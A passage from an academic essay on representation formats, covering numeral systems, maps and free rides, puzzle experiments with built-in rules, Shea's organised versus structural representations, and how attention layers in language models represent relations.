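3. Get the base values: 4 and 2.
4. Multiply the base values: 4 × 2 = 8.
5. Attach the power to the product: 8 × 10² = 800.

In Greek all five steps are internal, because one letter stands for both the base value and the power, and the reader has to separate them mentally. The 1993 text is inconsistent about Arabic numerals. Its general rule makes steps 1, 2 and 5 external whenever a notation shows powers externally, as Arabic notation does by position. Its sentence about Arabic numerals instead lists steps 1, 2 and 4, then adds that step 4 is internal for anyone who uses a memorised multiplication table. The general rule must be the intended one, since the shapes 4 and 2 don't show that their product is 8. On either list Arabic has three external steps and Greek has none, which is why Zhang and Norman call Arabic numerals more efficient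 for multiplication. In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), Zhang and Norman again use multiplication as their example to argue that hard numerical tasks interweave information on the page with information in the head.

Counting external steps does not measure effort, though. Step 2 is external only if the layout on the page takes the place of adding, as it does when someone shifts each row of a long multiplication one place to the left. The one report from a person who tried both systems comes from the historian of mathematics Paul Tannery. According to De Cruz and colleagues, he practised Greek numerals and reported in 1882 that calculations "took little longer" than with modern ones. He gave no further details, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that practice can make a heavy memory load bearable.

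Multiplying Roman numerals is also easier than its reputation suggests. To multiply XXVII by XV, a reader multiplies every sign in one numeral by every sign in the other. Multiplying by X gives CCLXX, and multiplying by V gives LLXXVVV. Combining and regrouping the signs gives CCCCV, which is 405. This takes ten small products, compared with four for 27 × 15 in Arabic numerals, but the products are easy. X times X is C, X times V is L, and the hardest, V times V, is XXV.

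Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, measured such trade-offs by simulating pencil-and-paper addition and multiplication with Roman and Arabic numerals. Their models count elementary operations, including reading a symbol, shifting attention to another place on the paper, retrieving a fact from long-term memory, holding an intermediate result in mind, and writing or deleting a symbol. They conclude that Roman numerals require fewer internal resources than Arabic ones and that the two systems are computationally similar as well as informationally equivalent. This fits the worked examples, in which Roman notation requires fewer remembered facts but more reading and writing of signs. Nobody knows how long a practised Roman would have taken, however, and the operation counts can predict human performance only with assumptions about how much time or effort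 each operation takes. The results also depend on the algorithms chosen for the simulation.

### Teaching people new numerals

Experiments with familiar numerals can't easily separate the effects of the notation from those of years of schooling, so some psychologists invent notations and teach them to adults. In *Learning Number Notations*, Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) compared a sign-value system, in which each sign has a fixed value as in additive Roman numerals, with a place-value system. Both used base 3 and three invented signs. If A, B and C stand for the signs worth 1, 3 and 9, five is written BAA in the sign-value system.

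In the experiment, 204 adults were randomly assigned to two numeral systems, 102 to each. Each participant watched the first twelve numerals of their system appear in order sixty times, at half a second per numeral. They were not told the system's rules, only that each numeral stood for a quantity and that they should learn the order. Then, in 528 trials, they chose the larger of two numerals. Half of the trials used the twelve numerals from training, and half used the next twelve, which participants had not seen.

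| | Sign-value | Place-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, trained numerals | 89% | 81% |
| Correct, new numerals | 85% | 76% |
| Numerals in the right position when ordering all twelve | 8.4 | 7.8 |

The differences in the comparison task were moderate (about half a standard deviation), and the difference in the ordering task was not statistically significant. The sign-value group was about a tenth of a second slower on the trained numerals, so some of its lead in accuracy there may reflect greater care. On the new numerals, the groups took about the same time and the accuracy gap was just as wide.

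Success on new numerals is the more interesting result, because people cannot recall a numeral they have never seen. As a check, Weiers and colleagues had another 102 adults learn twelve numerals picked at random from both systems, in a random order. This group scored 53 per cent on both trained and new numerals, barely above chance, and put an average of only 1.4 numerals in the right position. An orderly notation lets people learn quickly and extend what they have learned.

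In the sign-value group, accuracy was 95 per cent when the longer numeral was the larger one and 79 per cent when it was the smaller, so people evidently used length some of the time, even though it can mislead them in that notation. Length is a better guide to size in place-value notation, but the place-value group had little chance to use it. The lengths that Weiers and colleagues report imply that the place-value system had no zero, that all its trained numerals had one or two signs, and that all its new ones had three, so length could not help people compare two new numerals. The study is good evidence that people pick up the order of sign-value numerals more easily than that of place-value numerals from brief exposure, but it is weaker evidence about systems like Arabic and provides no evidence about arithmetic.

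Weiers and colleagues know of only one earlier direct comparison, by Krajcsi and Szabó (2012), and it did include arithmetic. Krajcsi and Szabó explained two invented base-4 systems to participants before testing them. They also found better performance with sign-value notation, in both addition and comparison.

### How people compare two-digit numbers

If digit shapes are nominal, the reader must supply the order of the digits. Moyer and Landauer reported in 1967 that people are faster to say which digit is larger for 1 and 9 than for 8 and 9. This is an example of the symbolic distance effect, in which people compare items that are far apart in an order faster or more accurately than neighbours. The same thing happens when people compare the lengths of lines. If people stored the order of the digits as a memorised table of pairs, there would be no reason to expect this effect, so many psychologists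 have inferred that people convert digits into something like an inner quantity.

People may convert a two-digit numeral as a whole in this way, or they may work with its digits. Zhang and Wang, in *The Integration of Internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks*, distinguish three ways people might compare two such numerals. In sequential comparison, people compare the tens first and turn to the units only if the tens are equal. In parallel comparison, they process both pairs of digits at once, so the units can help or interfere. In holistic comparison, only the distance between the two whole values matters. Earlier experiments, in which participants held a standard such as 55 in memory and compared one numeral at a time with it, had favoured the holistic account.

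Zhang and Wang showed both numerals on the screen. Thirty-two students chose the larger one in 312 trials, in which one numeral was always 55 or 65. For numerals above 65, the units digit had no reliable effect on speed, and response times jumped at the boundaries between decades, which fits sequential comparison. Below 65, each step up in the units digit added about 14 milliseconds. Students were also slower with 36 to 39 than with 41 to 44, although holistic comparison should be faster for 36 to 39 because they are further from 65. Processing the units in parallel would explain the delay, because 6, 7, 8 and 9 are larger than the 5 in 65 and so favour the wrong answer. The results for 55 were similar but less clear, and did not include this reversal.

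Zhang and Wang tested only Arabic numerals, which is too narrow a basis for calling their findings "clearly evidence" against a common internal representation for all types of number representation. They also changed three things at once by displaying both numerals, alternating between two standards, and asking which numeral was larger instead of whether one was larger or smaller than a standard. Any of these changes could have altered the strategy people used. Faulkenberry, Cruise and Shaki varied the instructions and found that people still showed interference between tens and units when told to treat a two-digit number as a whole.

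## How maps and physical layouts enforce relations by themselves

Once a mapmaker has put a dot for each town in the right place, the dots have the same relations of direction and distance as the towns, including relations the mapmaker never thought about. A map reader therefore needs to remember much less than someone reading 447, who has to remember that 7 is more than 4 because the shapes of the digits don't show it.

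### Four towns on a road

Suppose Ashby, Brill, Corley and Dunmere lie along a straight road that runs from west to east, and a mapmaker places their dots one at a time. Placing the second dot fixes the east-west order of one pair of towns. The third dot fixes the order of two more pairs and the fourth fixes three more, making six. In general, n dots fix the order of n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so fifty dots fix 1,225.

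A writer can instead list one sentence for each pair, such as "Ashby is east of Brill". As with the table of four heights, only 24 of the 64 possible lists describe a possible order. In 16 of the other 40, three towns form a circle, each east of the one before, and the fourth town is east or west of them all. In the remaining 24, the circle runs through all four towns. For example, Brill is east of Ashby, Corley is east of Brill, Dunmere is east of Corley, and Ashby is east of Dunmere. A reader can catch all 40 by counting how many towns each town is east of, since a list is consistent exactly when the four counts are 0, 1, 2 and 3. But the reader has to know this test and apply it.

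Nobody can draw any of the 40, just as nobody can cut paper bars whose lengths contradict each other.

The same is true of distances on a map drawn to scale. Someone can write that Ashby is 10 km from Brill, Brill is 10 km from Corley, and Ashby is 30 km from Corley in a straight line, but no three dots on a map can show those distances. Four towns scattered over a plain have six distances between them, and any five leave at most two possible values for the sixth.

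A table of positions gives the same protection against contradiction as a drawing. If a table lists towns by their distance along a road, with Ashby at 3 km and Brill at 11 km, no choice of distances can make the order circular, because each town has a single position and the order follows from the positions. With a drawing, the reader can see which town is nearest to Ashby without subtracting, so the table and the drawing are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

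The philosopher Elisabeth Camp uses a similar contrast in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* to criticise theories that treat maps as collections of sentences. Pratt (1993), for example, analyses a map as a set of pairs, each consisting of a symbol and a location. Camp accepts that such a theory can give the right conditions for a map to be true. But under this theory, a reader must use the pairs and some general principles about locations to infer that the post office is closer to the park than to the grocery store. Camp thinks maps show such relations directly.

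Enforcement can also be a disadvantage. Around the globe, "east of" forms a circle. A traveller who keeps going east from London reaches Delhi, then Tokyo, then Los Angeles, then London again. A flat world map has to break the circle somewhere. If the break is in the Pacific, Los Angeles ends up at the far left and Tokyo at the far right, although the shorter way from Tokyo to Los Angeles is east.

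### Free rides

Atsushi Shimojima, who studies diagrams, calls this kind of benefit a free ride. Carter (2021) explains in *“Free rides” in Mathematics* that a representation provides a free ride if it lets anyone who records certain information in it also read off a consequence of that information. A mapmaker who places Brill east of Ashby and Corley east of Brill can see that Corley is east of Ashby without applying a rule of transitivity.

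Free rides also occur in representations that don't show geography, such as tables. Shimojima's *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* uses a table with a row for each printer and a column for each function. A circle in a cell means that the printer has the function, and a blank means that it doesn't. Suppose printer A has only functions 1 and 3, B has only 3 and 4, and C has only 1, 3 and 6. Someone who fills in these three rows can then see that column 2 is blank, so none of the three printers has function 2, and that column 3 is all circles, so all three have function 3.

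Shimojima attributes free rides to a match between complete tables and complete situations. A table of six printers and six functions has 36 cells, so there are 2³⁶ possible tables, one for each way the printers could have or lack the functions. Each premise rules out some of these tables. Whatever is true in all the remaining tables must be true in the one someone draws, so valid conclusions appear on the page without a separate step of deduction.

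The same match has a drawback, which Shimojima calls over-specificity. The sentence "exactly two printers have function 1" is true in about 16 billion of the tables. Anyone who draws one of them has to choose which two printers have the function and fill in the 30 cells for the other functions, so the finished table gives a lot of information that nobody intended to convey.

A reader cannot tell from a map alone which relations follow from what the mapmaker knew and which were arbitrary choices. Suppose a mapmaker knows only that Brill and Corley are both east of Ashby. The mapmaker still has to draw one further east than the other, or both equally far east, and a later reader may mistake this choice for a fact. Two sentences could record what the mapmaker knew without specifying whether Brill or Corley is further east.

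Free rides still take effort. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, point out that people do much of the inference while constructing a diagram, searching it and reading off conclusions. To add Dunmere to the map, for example, the mapmaker has to find a spot that fits everything already known about it. Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, describe people as handing part of a reasoning task over to operations on external aids, such as sentences, physical models and diagrams. They explain each aid's advantages by the constraints that govern it.

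### The price of being specific

Stenning and Oberlander use "specificity" to mean that a system requires its users to fill in certain kinds of information. In their example, which comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, the word "triangle" covers equilateral, isosceles and irregular triangles, but anyone who draws a triangle has to draw one of these. In the strictest kind of system, each diagram fits exactly one situation. Most real systems are less strict because they have conventions that let one diagram stand for several situations.

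Stenning and Oberlander think this limitation makes diagrams easy to use. Their later paper, *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), proposes that graphical representations "limit abstraction and thereby aid 'processibility'", meaning how easily people can work with them. A reader looking at one definite case doesn't have to keep track of alternatives. When a task requires alternatives that the diagram can't express, the diagram may get in the way.

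Without a special convention, a single map can't express "Ashby is north of Brill or of Corley." The three towns can lie in six orders from north to south, and the sentence is true in the four where Ashby isn't the southernmost. A map shows only one of these orders, so the mapmaker would need four maps and a note that one of them is right.

General claims are also hard to put on a map. Camp, who had discussed the strengths and limits of maps in *Thinking with Maps* (2007), gives the example of someone in a red shirt who is carrying a gun. A mapmaker has to place the person somewhere, at least roughly, but a sentence can leave the location out. "Everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun" is even harder to map. The mapmaker can put a gun marker with every red-shirt marker, but the reader then has to assume that the map shows everyone in a red shirt.

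Denials rely on the same assumption. If a published road map marks petrol stations and has none at a certain junction, most readers conclude that there isn't one there. But if a sketch of the way to a party marks a petrol station just before an important turn, nobody concludes that it is the only one on the route. Camp notes that how strongly an absence counts depends on the map's purpose and authority. The blank paper is the same in both cases, so readers have to rely on what they know about the mapmaker's aims.

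Mapmakers can add conventions to show alternatives. Camp suggests stripes or flashing lights, so that two flashing dots could mean that Ashby is in one place or the other. The "or" then comes from the meaning someone has assigned to flashing, not from the layout. Such conventions also reduce the free rides. If Ashby and Brill each have two flashing dots, the map covers four arrangements, and the reader has to check all four before concluding that Ashby is north of Brill. With ten such towns there are 1,024 arrangements.

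Some conventions let one diagram cover several arrangements. In Euler's circles, a traditional method in logic, each circle stands for a class of things. "All A are B" fits two arrangements, one with circle A inside circle B and one where the circles coincide. Stenning and Oberlander cover both by drawing A inside B and shading the regions that must have members. The unshaded ring around A may or may not have any. The geometry still shows that nothing in A is outside B, but the reader has to know what the shading means, and such conventions can be hard to use. *Information enforcement and learning with interactive graphical systems* reports that students had more difficulty with the conventions of the least specific of the several systems compared.

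Camp's own examples show that a map can leave some distances open without stripes or shading. Someone who hopes to win the lottery might draw a plan of a future estate, with a pond, gardens and a grand house, but choose neither a scale nor a site. The plan fixes the proportions between distances but not the distances themselves. If it shows the pond twice as far from the house as the flower garden, the pond will be twice as far on the estate too.

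### The Underground map

London's Underground map goes further and doesn't even keep distances in proportion. It still shows the order of the stations on each line and where passengers can change lines. Maps generally omit information, make shapes more regular and use inconsistent scales, as Tversky observes in *Some Ways that Maps and Diagrams Communicate*, and the Underground map is an extreme case.

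The relations that the Underground map keeps still provide free rides. On a line of ten stations with no branches or loops, the drawing shows which station lies between the other two for each of the 120 possible sets of three. Passengers can also count stops or trace a route to see where they need to change. *Sketching Formal Semantics of Graphical Meaning Derivation* gives the example of a hub, which the map shows through a concentration of lines at one station, without a separate symbol.

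Distance is different because every line on paper has some length, so a mapmaker can't draw a connection without giving it one. By convention, these lengths don't represent distance and readers ignore them, just as readers of the paper bars ignore their colours. Length is harder to ignore than colour, though, because on most other maps it does stand for distance. A passenger who forgets the convention may take a train between stations that are a short walk apart.

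The flat page causes a similar problem with connections. If each of five stations has a direct link to every other, there are ten links, and at least two of them must cross in any drawing on a flat page. Lines can also cross at different depths where passengers can't change between them. So a crossing on the map can't by itself mean an interchange, and the map needs a separate symbol for interchanges.

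The map therefore supports the account, provided one applies it to each relation separately. The Underground map explicitly encodes station order, because a simple reader can follow the line, but it does not encode distance, even though a reader with a ruler could measure every gap. The marks themselves are specific, and conventions determine how much of that specificity carries over to the content.

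### Building the rules into the pieces

Physical objects can enforce rules as well as relations. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested whether this helps people by using versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves three pieces of different sizes between three places to reach a given arrangement. They reversed the usual order of sizes, so that larger pieces go on top of smaller ones. The rules were as follows:

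1. Move only one piece at a time.
2. Move a piece only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest piece in a place.

In the main experiment, 18 students each played three versions of a game, with the same rules and the same 27 possible arrangements. One version used oranges on plates, and players had to remember all three rules. Another used rings on poles, and players didn't have to remember rule 3 because they couldn't remove a ring from beneath another. The last used stacked cups full of coffee. Players couldn't take a cup from under another, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had to remember only rule 1.

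| Version | Rules to remember | Rules built in | Games in which the smallest piece reached its final place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 1, 2, 3 | none | 11 of 18 |
| Rings | 1, 2 | 3 | 10 of 18 |
| Coffee cups | 1 | 2, 3 | 16 of 18 |

Students took the most time and made the most moves and errors with the oranges. They did best on all three measures with the coffee cups, and the differences between these two versions were statistically significant. Results for the rings fell in between. Students made significantly fewer errors with the rings than with the oranges, but no other difference involving the rings was significant. All the errors broke rules that students had to remember. After the game, few students could state the rules built into the coffee version, although they had followed them throughout.

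The lack of errors on built-in rules is unsurprising where the objects make an error impossible, as when one ring is trapped under another. The coffee rule is more interesting because students could have broken it. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that this rule depends on cultural knowledge, since students had to imagine themselves as restaurant staff who shouldn't spill coffee in front of customers. Part of the rule was therefore still in students' heads, but they already knew that part and didn't have to memorise it for the experiment.

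Zhang and Norman offer two explanations for the advantage of built-in rules. The first is that players can check these rules by looking, which leaves more working memory for planning. The second is that the coffee cups may have hinted at a good strategy, getting the smallest piece into its final place first. Once either the smallest or the middle piece is in place, the puzzle needs only three more moves, and students finished in three moves in 52 of the 54 games. Judging from the table, this hint seems to have contributed to the result for the coffee cups, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of having fewer rules to remember.

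Building rules into the objects can make a puzzle harder when those rules are additions to the puzzle rather than ones it already has. In another experiment, 24 students had to remember only rule 1, while the objects enforced either no other rule, rule 3, rules 2 and 3, or those two and a fourth rule. The fourth rule banned the smallest and largest pieces from sharing a place without the middle one, and Zhang and Norman enforced it with cups of tea whose shapes prevented them from stacking that way. Nobody made an error, but the puzzle generally became harder as the number of built-in rules increased, even after Zhang and Norman divided the solution times by the minimum number of moves. Each rule removes possible moves, and the shortest solution grew from two moves to eight.

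A separate group of 24 students had to remember every rule, and they generally found the puzzle harder than the group with built-in rules did. The version with three rules was the hardest for them, taking up to ten times as long as the version with one. Zhang and Norman suggest that the fourth rule helped by leaving fewer options, but the difference between three and four rules was not statistically significant.

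Zhang and Norman's last experiment kept the rules of the puzzle the same and varied what determined the ranking of the pieces, which the rules refer to. Thirty-six students had to remember all three rules, with the pieces ranked by size, vertical position or colour. People can see the order of sizes and positions, but the order of the colours (red, then green, then yellow) was arbitrary and students had to memorise it. Students were somewhat faster and made fewer errors with size than with colour, as expected if visible order always helps, but the differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because an order of three colours is easy to memorise. They were significantly faster and made fewer errors with position than with either size or colour. Zhang and Norman suggest that people use location to link an object's other visible properties, so a puzzle that already uses location saves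 them a step.

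## When similarity between vehicles matters and when a relation is itself a sign

A map shows many towns at once, so a reader can compare one dot with another. Other representations, such as a colour-changing bath thermometer, show one thing at a time. The thermometer has a single patch that turns redder for hotter water and bluer for colder. Similar colours still stand for similar temperatures, so the possible colours have an order, even though the thermometer never shows a relation between two colours.

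The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced the term "organisation" for what the thermometer has. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea defines it more exactly and argues that other writers have confused organisation with structural representation, his term for what a map has.

### Lanterns, alarm calls, dances and maps

In a nominal system, as on Stevens's nominal scale, two vehicles are only the same or different. Godfrey-Smith's example is Paul Revere's signal in the American Revolution, which was one lantern if the British army was coming by land and two if by sea. Two lanterns are more than one, but this ordering matches no ordering of the routes, and the signallers could have swapped the meanings without losing anything. Vervet monkeys' different alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards make other monkeys look up, look down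 and climb, respectively. These calls are also nominal, because no systematic relation between them matches a relation between the predators or the responses.

A family of vehicles is organised if a single systematic rule determines the contents of all its members and, as a result, similar vehicles stand for similar contents. The honeybee's waggle dance is a natural example, in which more waggles mean that the nectar is further away. The members of a family exclude one another; for example, a dance can't have both two waggles and three. If Revere had used the brightness of a lantern to signal the size of the army, the possible brightnesses would also have formed an organised family.

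Without the rule, a match between similar vehicles and similar contents isn't enough to make representations organised. Suppose bees had thirteen separate mechanisms, one for each of thirteen distances, and the number of waggles just happened to rise with distance. Shea would not count these dances as organised. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2023) take a similar view of analogue representation in *The Structure of Analog Representation*. They define it by the rules that interpret the vehicles, not by the vehicles or contents alone, and allow a system to be more or less analogue.

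A structural representation is a complex representation in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles stand for. On a map, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns. Two bee dances also differ by some number of waggles, but on the standard account no bee responds to that difference, because each follower reacts to the waggles in a single dance. Shea concludes that the difference represents nothing and that the dance is merely organised. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has argued that the time and place of the performance are meaningful parts of the dance. Shea disagrees, and adds that bees don't respond to the interval between two dances either.

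To turn the lanterns into an organised system, the signallers would have to replace their two separate agreements with one rule. Swapping two signals shows the difference. If vervets swapped their eagle and snake calls, along with the responses, the system would work as well as before. Swapping two brightnesses in the army scheme would spoil the rule, because observers would have to remember the exception.

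The bee dance would be a structural representation only if some bee responded to a relation between two dances because of what that relation stands for. For example, a bee might watch two dances and choose the one with fewer waggles in order to reach the nearer nectar. The relation must affect behaviour, but that alone is not enough. If two dances in quick succession merely confused the bees, the interval between them would affect behaviour without representing anything. A map also stops serving as a structural representation when a driver uses it only to check whether a town appears on it.

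Organised families and structural representations both carry relations in their form, and the paper bars can be used as either. Measuring one bar to find a person's height relies only on organisation, but laying two bars side by side to see who is taller uses the relation between them as a sign.

### A neuron that adds

Revere's lanterns carried a message because people had agreed on a code, but no such agreement exists for neurons. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn that applying assumptions about public signs, such as maps and diagrams, to brains and AI systems causes many difficulties. Shea's classification of inner representations relies instead on cause and effect.

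His main example is a circuit of three neurons whose firing rates represent numbers of objects. Suppose each neuron fires ten times a second for every object it represents. If neuron 1 fires 30 times a second for three objects and neuron 2 fires 50 times a second for five, neuron 3 combines their activity and fires 80 times a second, which represents eight. Each neuron's possible rates form an organised family, and the circuit adds numbers by adding rates.

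Neuron 2 fires 20 more times a second than neuron 1, and its set contains two more objects. But neuron 3 would also fire 80 times a second if both inputs fired at 40, so it doesn't respond to the difference between them. We can describe how the circuit works using only the two input rates and the output rate. Shea therefore denies that any relation between neurons 1 and 2 represents a relation between the sets of objects.

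The circuit does depend on how the rates are organised. If someone reassigned the rates at random, so that 30 stood for five objects and 50 for eleven, adding them would give wrong answers. The only remedy would be a table of sums, which would need 210 entries for the numbers from one to twenty, even if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 shared an entry.

Subtraction makes the classification harder. Suppose neuron 3 fires at the rate of neuron 2 minus the rate of neuron 1. It then fires at 20 for inputs of 30 and 50 and for inputs of 60 and 80, so its response depends only on the difference between them. Shea mentions that brains calculate differences as well as sums with such magnitudes, which he classes as merely organised. But Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, treats a similar comparison as structural. Many animals return to food by storing a view from the site and moving to reduce the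 difference between that view and the current one. That difference corresponds to the distance from the food. It's hard to see why subtracting views should make a relation into a sign if subtracting firing rates doesn't, so the boundary between merely organised and structural representations is less sharp than the adding circuit suggests.

### What organisation is good for

An organised family takes little machinery to implement because one mechanism can serve every member. The mantis shrimp, by contrast, seems to have a separate detector for each of a dozen colours, with no common scale of similarity. A shared mechanism also extends to new cases. Even if bees evolved without ever finding nectar exactly 400 metres away, a four-waggle dance would still send them the right distance.

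Organisation also limits the damage from errors. A bee that miscounts by one waggle searches a little too near or too far, whereas a vervet that mistakes an eagle call for a snake call looks in the wrong direction. But a nominal system with a few very different signals can avoid small errors altogether. Fog could make a bright lantern that signals a large army look like a dim one that signals a smaller army, but two lanterns some distance apart are hard to mistake for one.

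Shea adds to these known benefits the claim that organised families are useful for computation. An organism with separate, unrelated detectors for 3, 7 and 11 could respond correctly to flowers with those numbers of petals, but it would have no simple way to add the numbers. If firing rates represent the numbers, one physical process can add any pair in the range. He calls this a processing structure, meaning that steps between vehicles match useful steps between their contents. In a structural representation, by contrast, a relation within the representation has its own content.

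### Is the claim trivial?

Someone could describe almost any physical process as almost any computation if they assigned contents in a contrived enough way. Philosophers have therefore worried that a wall or a bucket of water might count as a computer. The same worry applies to the claim that some neural processes are suited to particular computations. The circuit that adds firing rates would multiply numbers if each rate were proportional to the logarithm of the number it stood for. Suppose the rate is zero for one object and rises by ten each time the number of objects doubles. Then 4 has a rate of 20, 8 has a rate of 30, and the sum of the rates, 50, stands for 32, the product of 4 and 8.

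Shea replies that the similarities among vehicles must first affect processing, so that similar values have similar causes and effects. Two neurons may fire in synchrony, for example, but this is irrelevant unless something downstream detects it. The vehicles also need a usable link to the world, such as a correlation between firing rate and the number of objects. One can ask what the circuit can compute only after these conditions are met. The logarithmic interpretation is a candidate only if the firing rates actually follow the logarithms.

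This rules out the bucket of water but doesn't pick out a single interpretation. If the input rates correlate with the objects' total surface area as well as their number, the same circuit can calculate either total. Shea expects the system's task to narrow the options and leaves the rest to a future theory of content.

He also calls treating firing rate as proportional to number a harmless simplification. It does not affect the definition of organisation, because similar rates also stand for similar numbers under the logarithmic rule. But it does change what the circuit computes, since the same circuit adds numbers if rates are proportional to them and multiplies them if rates are proportional to their logarithms. To know what a network computes, one therefore needs to know the exact rule as well as the fact that similar vehicles have similar contents.

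### Can structural representation separate maps from detectors?

Many philosophers hold that structural representations are a distinctive and especially clear kind of representation because a system exploits a structural correspondence. Artiga calls this view structuralism. It is appealing partly because it could distinguish inner maps from detectors, such as thermostats and light-sensitive cells, which many philosophers hesitate to call representations.

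A loose definition includes the detectors. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. In Artiga's simplified example, a cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The ratio between the cell's states therefore corresponds to a ratio between the sounds, and the cricket escapes because each state occurs at the right time.

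Building on earlier suggestions, Artiga proposes a test of whether a system uses the correspondence between relations. If strengthening the correspondence makes success more likely and weakening it makes success less likely, this is some evidence that the system uses it. Suppose an injection made the cricket's cell fire 100 times as fast when on, while each state still occurred with the right sound. The cricket would escape as often as before, so the ratio is irrelevant. The primary visual cortex may fail the same test. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but if this layout only reduces wiring, moving the cells without changing their connections would not affect vision.

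Artiga then sets out a series of definitions, each stricter than the one before.

| What the definition requires | Example that meets it |
|---|---|
| A structural correspondence explains how the system uses individual vehicles successfully | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also relies on relations between vehicles matching relations in the world | A bee's learned link between a colour and sugar |
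| Some component responds to the relation between vehicles | Neurons that fire together to show that "yellow" and "round" belong to one object |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the vehicles | Comparison of a stored view with the current one |
| The system can work without current input from the world | A rat's use of place cells, which fire in particular locations, to plan a route |

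His argument against structuralism runs as follows:

1. The looser definitions include detectors or simple learned associations, so they don't pick out a distinctive kind.
2. The stricter definitions add features such as working without current input, which is important for representation in its own right.
3. Since detectors also depend on structural correspondences, the added features are the likelier explanation of why the stricter cases are such clear representations.
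4. These features can occur separately, so a definition that bundles them together may not pick out a natural kind.

Step 3 is open to doubt, because the features may matter only in combination. A rat that activates its place cells while standing still can plan a route only if the order of the activity matches the layout of the places. Artiga accepts that correspondences help explain success and presents step 3 as an inference to the best explanation. Step 4 is harder to dispute, because even a simple detector can work offline. Daily body clocks, for example, can keep time for days without input from the environment.

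Shea's scheme survives this criticism because it doesn't depend on structuralism. He counts a bee dance and a lantern signal as representations, although neither is structural.

Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, rejects the distinction between organised and structural systems. He argues that a thermometer and a map differ only in their dimensions. A thermometer normally shows how temperature varies over time, but a grid of thermometers would form a heat map, showing how temperature varies across a region. Maley also wants to separate representations from the operations a system performs on them, because a photograph is the same kind of representation whatever anyone does with it.

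Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, replies that adding dimensions to a medium doesn't add the operations needed to exploit them. This seems right as far as Shea's question goes. A grid of thermometers has spatial relations that someone could use, but a technician who checks one thermometer at a time doesn't use them. The disagreement is partly about words. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* points out that the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's older definition requires only a matching relation, whether or not that relation has content, and questions whether Shea's stricter usage fits the mind sciences. Under either definition, whether a later process responds to the relation is an empirical question.

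### Clusters that work as symbols

A neural network can contain nominal and organised representations in the same set of activations. Shea borrows a 2015 definition from the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in which a symbol's only property is whether it is identical to another symbol. The names Pam and Sam look more alike than Pam and Zadie, but a reader can't infer anything about the people from that. Similarity between activation vectors usually does matter, because a network tends to process similar vectors in similar ways.

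Later layers can still turn regions of activation space into symbols. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when its input is above 5, and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 6 and 9 then have the same effect, while 4.9 and 5.1 have different effects. If later layers divide a whole space into ten regions in this way, and differences within a region have no further effect, each region is a symbol.

Shea illustrates the idea with a plot of activation vectors from a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The vectors form visible clusters, but the plot doesn't show how later layers process them. A researcher could test whether a cluster works as a symbol by moving a vector around inside it and checking whether anything downstream changes.

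Mixed cases are also possible. Clusters might stand for categories while a vector's position inside its cluster indicates the individual's size. Or the positions of whole clusters might carry graded content. For example, Ben, Ada, Dov and Cleo might each have a cluster, with the four clusters lying along a line in order of height. If later layers relied on position along that line, the network would represent identity nominally and height by an organised rule.

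*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in models working on patterns such as ABA and ABB, where different tokens can take the place of A and B. In two types of head, the similarities among outputs mainly matched what abstract variables would produce, but the outputs still kept some information about the particular token. These similarities don't show whether later layers use that information.

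### What attention adds

Mallory argues that language models use several formats at once. Some methods of dividing text into tokens are purely nominal. Other representations have an analogue structure that mirrors something in the world. Attention heads let the model exploit relations between activations, which makes structural representation possible.

For tokens i and j, an attention head calculates a score that is proportional to

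(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activation vectors at the two tokens, and W_Q and W_K are sets of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so each score depends on how the two vectors relate. Suppose the weights turn the current token's vector into (1, 2) and two earlier tokens' vectors into (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The scores are 4 and −1, so the head takes much more information from the first of the earlier tokens.

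Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent neural network, an older design that compresses the preceding tokens into one vector and has no separate operation for comparing the vectors of two tokens. Such comparisons may be harder for a recurrent network rather than impossible, since it could learn to compare a new token with whatever that one vector retains of earlier ones.

An attention score alone doesn't show that a relation represents anything. According to *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), the relations that attention heads pick up may reflect meaning, grammar or the position of words in a sentence. A high score between "Ben" and "Ada" could mean only that the names are close together.

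Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates two questions. The first is whether later processing is causally sensitive to a relation. Slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to match some order in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. The second is whether the relation's match with the world explains the system's success. A frog's brain might respond to distances between its activity patterns, and those distances might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help explain how the frog behaves.

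Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick as evidence of causal sensitivity. They gave a language model the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often raised the rank of the right capital without making it the model's answer.

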